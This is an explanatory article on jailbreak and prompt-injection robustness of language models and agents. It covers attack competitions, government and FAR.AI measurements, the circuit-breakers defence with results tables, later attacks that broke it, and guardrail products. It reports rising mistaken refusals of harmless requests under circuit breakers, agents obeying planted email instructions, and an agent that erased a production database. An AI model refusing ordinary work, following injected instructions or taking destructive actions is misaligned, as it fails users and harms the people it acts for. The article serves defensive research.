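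A success rate of a few per cent can still be dangerous, because attackers can try repeatedly. In the 2025 competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and some targets were much harder to break than others. Contestants never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scored scenarios, but they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rules also favoured the attackers, who saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, although they couldn't continue the attack over several turns.

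The few attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time when Dziemian and colleagues tried them on the other models. Attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Training seems to remove the easy attacks first and leave those that exploit something many models share. The researchers therefore called for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model's training. Gray Swan had repeated the competition several times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

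A couple of AI models resisted attack better than Fredrikson expected in Gray Swan's Human Browser Agent Robustness Challenge. "I didn't think we were there yet," he told Latent Space. In the challenge, either a gig worker or an AI agent carried out tasks in a web browser. The attackers knew which they were facing and could use their best phishing or prompt injection. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60% to 70% of the time, he said. Some of the models were very easy to hijack, but the attackers found only a handful of successful attacks against a couple of them.

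Fredrikson thinks people and models fall for different things, so he didn't conclude that those models are safer than people. He said some leading models would still obey an email described as a simulation that told them to forward all future messages to a stranger, which no person would do. He gave no sample sizes for the challenge, so it is hard to know how reliable the comparison is. It is still evidence against any claim that agents are always easy to hijack.

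### What it takes to break leading models now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to break a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past every system they tested.

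The improvement is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said his team took about five hours to break one model for requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies investing in protecting a few areas, and he agreed with Kolter that the gains do not come from models becoming more capable. The time needed to break a model can therefore differ thirtyfold between subjects, which a single robustness score would not show.

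Automated attacks have improved as well. In February 2026, UK AISI announced one that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Gray Swan's founders told Latent Space that their own automated attacker now finds more weaknesses than people do in a fixed time, though they did not go as far as calling it superhuman. They also warned that a model's low attack success rate in a coding environment is poor evidence of its safety when operating a whole computer, where they expect attacks to succeed far more often.

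To measure robustness, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the results, published in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, though this does not show that they are unbreakable.

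FAR.AI and AISI both measure a product's safeguards as a whole, which can include filters around the model, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from training. Companies also differ greatly in how well they use known defences. FAR.AI published its rankings with a proposed minimum standard made up only of defences that developers already run in their products, so the makers of the weaker models could probably make their models much harder to break without new research.

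## The defences that followed from this view

Learning to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence, Fredrikson said in Carnegie Mellon University's July 2023 announcement. Adversarial training is the most direct way to use attacks for defence, but it protects best against the attacks used in training. In 2024 Fredrikson and nine co-authors, including Zou and Kolter, published a defence called circuit breakers that does not train on attacks. It targets the model's production of harmful output, which all successful jailbreaks have in common.

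### How circuit breakers work

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point. Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training adds states that lead to a refusal but leaves the harmful states within reach, so an attack only has to get the model past the refusal. Zou (2024) added in *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* that the harmful states are so well connected that a model that enters one goes on to give the whole answer.

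The 2024 defence therefore changes the harmful states themselves. Its designers need only a good enough collection of the outputs they want to prevent, so they don't have to foresee every prompt that might produce a bomb recipe. It can also take effect at any point in the reply.

Training uses two collections of text. For the first, the researchers had a language model without safety training write harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench test requests. For models that already refuse well, they found it practical to keep only the answers, since a request would trigger a refusal and the training would never reach the states behind the harmful output. The second collection contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that models tend to refuse by mistake. For Llama-3, they added examples of proper refusals so that the model would not forget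 how to refuse.

The researchers kept an unchanged copy of the original model, ran the same text through it and the model in training, and compared the two models' states. Training minimises this loss:

L = c_s · ReLU(cos(original state, new state)) + c_r · ‖original state − new state‖

The first term applies to the harmful text. The cosine is 1 if two states point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so this term pushes the new state away from the original only until the two are at right angles. The second term applies to the ordinary text and is the distance between the two states, so it penalises any change.

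In an invented example with only two numbers per state, the original model's state on a harmful passage is (3, 4). The new model starts out identical, so the cosine between their states is 1. If training moves the new model's state to (5, 0), the cosine falls to (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. At (4, −3) the cosine reaches 0, and the term no longer contributes to training. Meanwhile, the new model's state on an ordinary passage has moved from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), a distance of 0.5.

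The weights c_s and c_r set how much each term counts. c_s starts at its full value, which was 10 for Llama-3, and c_r starts at zero. During training, c_s falls steadily to half its starting value and c_r rises to the same level. Halfway through, they are 7.5 and 2.5, so with the new state at (5, 0), the loss in the example would be 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. Early training mostly disrupts the harmful states, and later training gives more weight to preserving ordinary behaviour. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one data-centre chip.

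When a model trained this way starts a harmful answer, it should produce a refusal or nonsense instead of finishing. In one test, Zou and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using a dangerous recipe. The model's internal states moved sharply away from those of the original model before it generated any words.

### What the tests showed

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench requests with nine kinds of attack and with none. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. For Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling internal states, it was 0.8%. These are the rates in per cent:

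| Attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, refusal training only | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (request alone) | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Manual | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Multilingual | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
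| Prefilling | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Input embedding | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| RepE attack | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |

The prefilling row shows most clearly that the idea works. In that attack, someone writes the first words of the model's reply, which defeats a defence that depends on how the reply begins. Circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. The last two attacks need full access to the model. One feeds it numbers that don't correspond to any text, and the other alters its internal states directly.

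The most effective attack on Mistral-7B with circuit breakers succeeded 23.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for R2D2, the version trained against GCG. But GCG succeeded slightly less often on R2D2 (7.8%) than on the model with circuit breakers.

Capability scores hardly changed. On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3-8B from 8.05 to 8.00, while Cygnet scored 8.21, higher than the model it came from. Refusals of harmless requests increased more. On 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside test of the released model, found a much larger rise, from 4% to 38.5%, on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed, unlike the first set, to provoke mistaken refusals. Still, a company whose customers ask about medicines or computer security would probably notice the increase.

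Circuit breakers also worked on a model that reads images. Zou and colleagues altered pictures to make the model comply with 133 harmful prompts, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit in tests of image classifiers. The original model complied 91.0% of the time and the protected one 14.3%. They also tried a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. With unaltered pictures, the instruction cut compliance from 77.4% to 12.0%. Under attack, the instructed model complied 96.2% of the time, slightly more than without the instruction.

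To test circuit breakers on agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone a convincing message about a fake lottery win. When they forced the model to begin its reply by calling a tool, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a standard test of tool use rose slightly.

An alternative is to monitor the model's internal states without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmful states and stop the reply when one appeared. Across five of the test conditions on Llama-3-8B, the better of two such monitors cut average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The monitor had an easier test, because the attackers didn't know about it and didn't try to fool it.

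The researchers acknowledge two limits. Circuit breakers only prevent content that a model should never produce, so they would not stop an attacker from making an image classifier call a cat a dog, since neither label is harmful. The researchers also concentrated on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. A third limit is that, although designers do not have to list the possible attacks, their training data still has to cover the harms. In the researchers' analysis, models trained on one category of harm were most robust in that category, and training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, carried over less well than training on a broad one.

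### Whether the result held up

Outside researchers soon argued that the paper had overestimated the models' robustness, reporting that the input embedding attack succeeded 100% of the time after a few simple changes. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, reported that human testers who could hold longer conversations got past Cygnet on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. Nasr, Carlini and Li's co-author Zifan Wang had all worked with Fredrikson on the 2023 attack.

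Some of these results count more against the paper than others. The embedding attack requires access that users of a closed chatbot don't have, although the researchers had presented it as a worst case. Their claim didn't cover longer conversations, but that is how people normally use chatbots. The 2025 result is the most damaging because it comes from the benchmark on which circuit breakers had looked strong.

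The closest thing to a reply from the original team is a talk Zou gave in October 2024. Gray Swan had invited the public to jailbreak 25 models, and Zou said that some of the Cygnet models were still unbroken after a month, while all the other models were jailbroken within about an hour. People had broken one Cygnet model with inventive prompts, though he considered the output only borderline harmful. The contestants had no access to the models' internals, and he conceded that attackers with full access could probably still break the models, for example by training them further. The version of the paper that Zou and his colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference that year has the same table of results as before.

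The month-long survival is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' 70.4%. The two groups may have attacked different versions of Cygnet or used different standards for what counted as a jailbreak. Zou was also describing his own company's contest. The contest does show that some of these models took far more effort to break than the rest.

Circuit breakers were meant to end the cycle in which developers repair a model after each new attack. The argument was that a harmful answer depends on the same internal states whatever the prompt, so a defence that removes those states should stop attacks nobody has invented yet. That follows only if the model has no other way of producing the answer. Training changes the states on a sample of harmful passages, without guaranteeing the same change on others, and later results suggest that an extensive search can find prompts that still produce harmful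 answers. A developer who uses circuit breakers would still have to look for new attacks and train again, though each round should start from a stronger model.

### Guarding the agent from outside

In his June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Fredrikson assumes that models will keep failing, and most of his advice concerns the defences to put around them. He recommends continuous testing, which Gray Swan does with Shade, a family of models trained to attack other models and the agents built on them. Fredrikson describes the task as finding an input that produces the outcome the attacker wants, much as he might have described GCG. According to Kolter, Gray Swan has to train its own attackers because leading models' safety training often makes them refuse to help.

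The founders said Shade found a way to break every example they gave it of real people using OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a person's computer and accounts. The examples covered a wide range of uses, so the problem was not limited to one careless configuration.

Gray Swan sells Cygnal, a guardrail model that checks what passes between the user, the agent's main model and its tools. Kolter gives most of the description of it in the interview. A customer writes its rules in ordinary language, for example that a certain agent must never touch a particular database, and Cygnal checks whether anything breaks them. He says it adds little cost because it is small compared with the model it guards. The company trains Cygnal on the attacks it finds through red teaming.

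This is a considerable change from 2024. The circuit-breakers paper called input and output filters "cumbersome" and resource-intensive, noted that attackers often got past them, and presented its own method as a way to avoid both guard models and training on attacks. One good reason for the change is that agents pose a different problem. A bomb recipe is harmful whoever asks for it, but whether an agent may email a spreadsheet depends on whose spreadsheet it is and where it is going, and general training can't settle that for every company. Training a separate model on attacks also avoids the main drawback of R2D2, since the agent's own model keeps its abilities.

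Fredrikson said the guardrail should block an action the agent is about to take if it would violate a policy. A coding agent reads a lot of text from strangers, and some of it will contain planted instructions. A company may want to know about them, he said, but it doesn't want the agent to abandon three hours of work just because it saw one.

Judging actions has an advantage over judging text because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways, but stealing a password still requires the agent to send it somewhere. Judging actions also covers mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the agent Fredrikson mentioned that erased a production database for no apparent reason. However, a harmful action can look innocent. Deleting a file can be routine or sabotage, depending on the task, so the guardrail needs to understand the context, which the attacker may have helped to write.

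Fredrikson has a commercial interest in these defences through Gray Swan, which profits both from finding weaknesses and from selling protection against them. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced in May, less than a month before the interview, that the company had raised $40 million. Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, and the announcement names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Kolter described an arrangement in which an insurer would use Shade to assess a company's risk and then recommend products such as Cygnal to reduce it, although he added that Gray Swan shouldn't be the only supplier. Kolter also sits on the board of OpenAI, whose models Gray Swan evaluates. None of this makes the advice wrong, but the company's performance claims should be treated with the same caution as any vendor's. The announcement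 says Cygnal is faster and more accurate than its rivals but gives no figures.

Independent research on similar defences offers some support for putting the check outside the agent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted to nine defence set-ups over more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only an output check in ordinary application code held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But looking for a known secret in a reply is much easier than deciding whether an action breaks a written policy, and Cygnal is a trained model rather than ordinary code. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could also get past separate filter models, and judged such filters useful but limited.

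Fredrikson's argument about trained models applies to guardrails too. Suppose attacks hijack an agent 5% of the time and the guardrail misses one hijack in ten. If the two failures were independent, an attack would succeed 0.5% of the time. An attacker who searches for text that fools both at once can succeed more often. Kolter said that proving such systems secure is a good goal but, like bug-free software, probably out of reach for now. He said the aim is a better balance between security and usefulness. He thought Cygnal was already quite good for coding agents but not yet able to cover everything OpenClaw can do.

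Both founders therefore want ordinary security measures beneath the guardrails. Kolter listed isolated environments, proper authentication and access controls. Fredrikson agreed and gave the example of a bank, where an agent like OpenClaw "can't just run rampant" across the network. He called a guardrail the best effort at the AI layer and said the platform itself should limit the agent to a reasonable set of things it needs. Kolter said that in practice most agents inherit the permissions of the person they work for. Fredrikson doubted that asking that person to approve each risky step would solve the problem, because people get used to saying yes.

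His most ambitious suggestion is to have AI agents write software whose security a computer can check by proof, a kind of software he worked on before he studied AI. A programmer writes the code along with a precise statement of what it must never do, and an algorithm verifies that it never does it. Fredrikson has also pursued such guarantees for image classifiers. Few companies use verified software, he said, because writing it can take 10 or 20 times as long as writing the same program in an ordinary language. The extra time matters much less if AI systems now write the code. People could still describe what they want in English, and the agent would produce the secure version.

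A proof of this kind would cover the code, not the model that wrote it. An agent could still obey an instruction planted in an email, but verified access rules would keep it away from the files the attacker requested. Someone would still have to state those rules exactly, and Kolter argues for Cygnal because many of the rules companies care about are, in his view, too vague for that.
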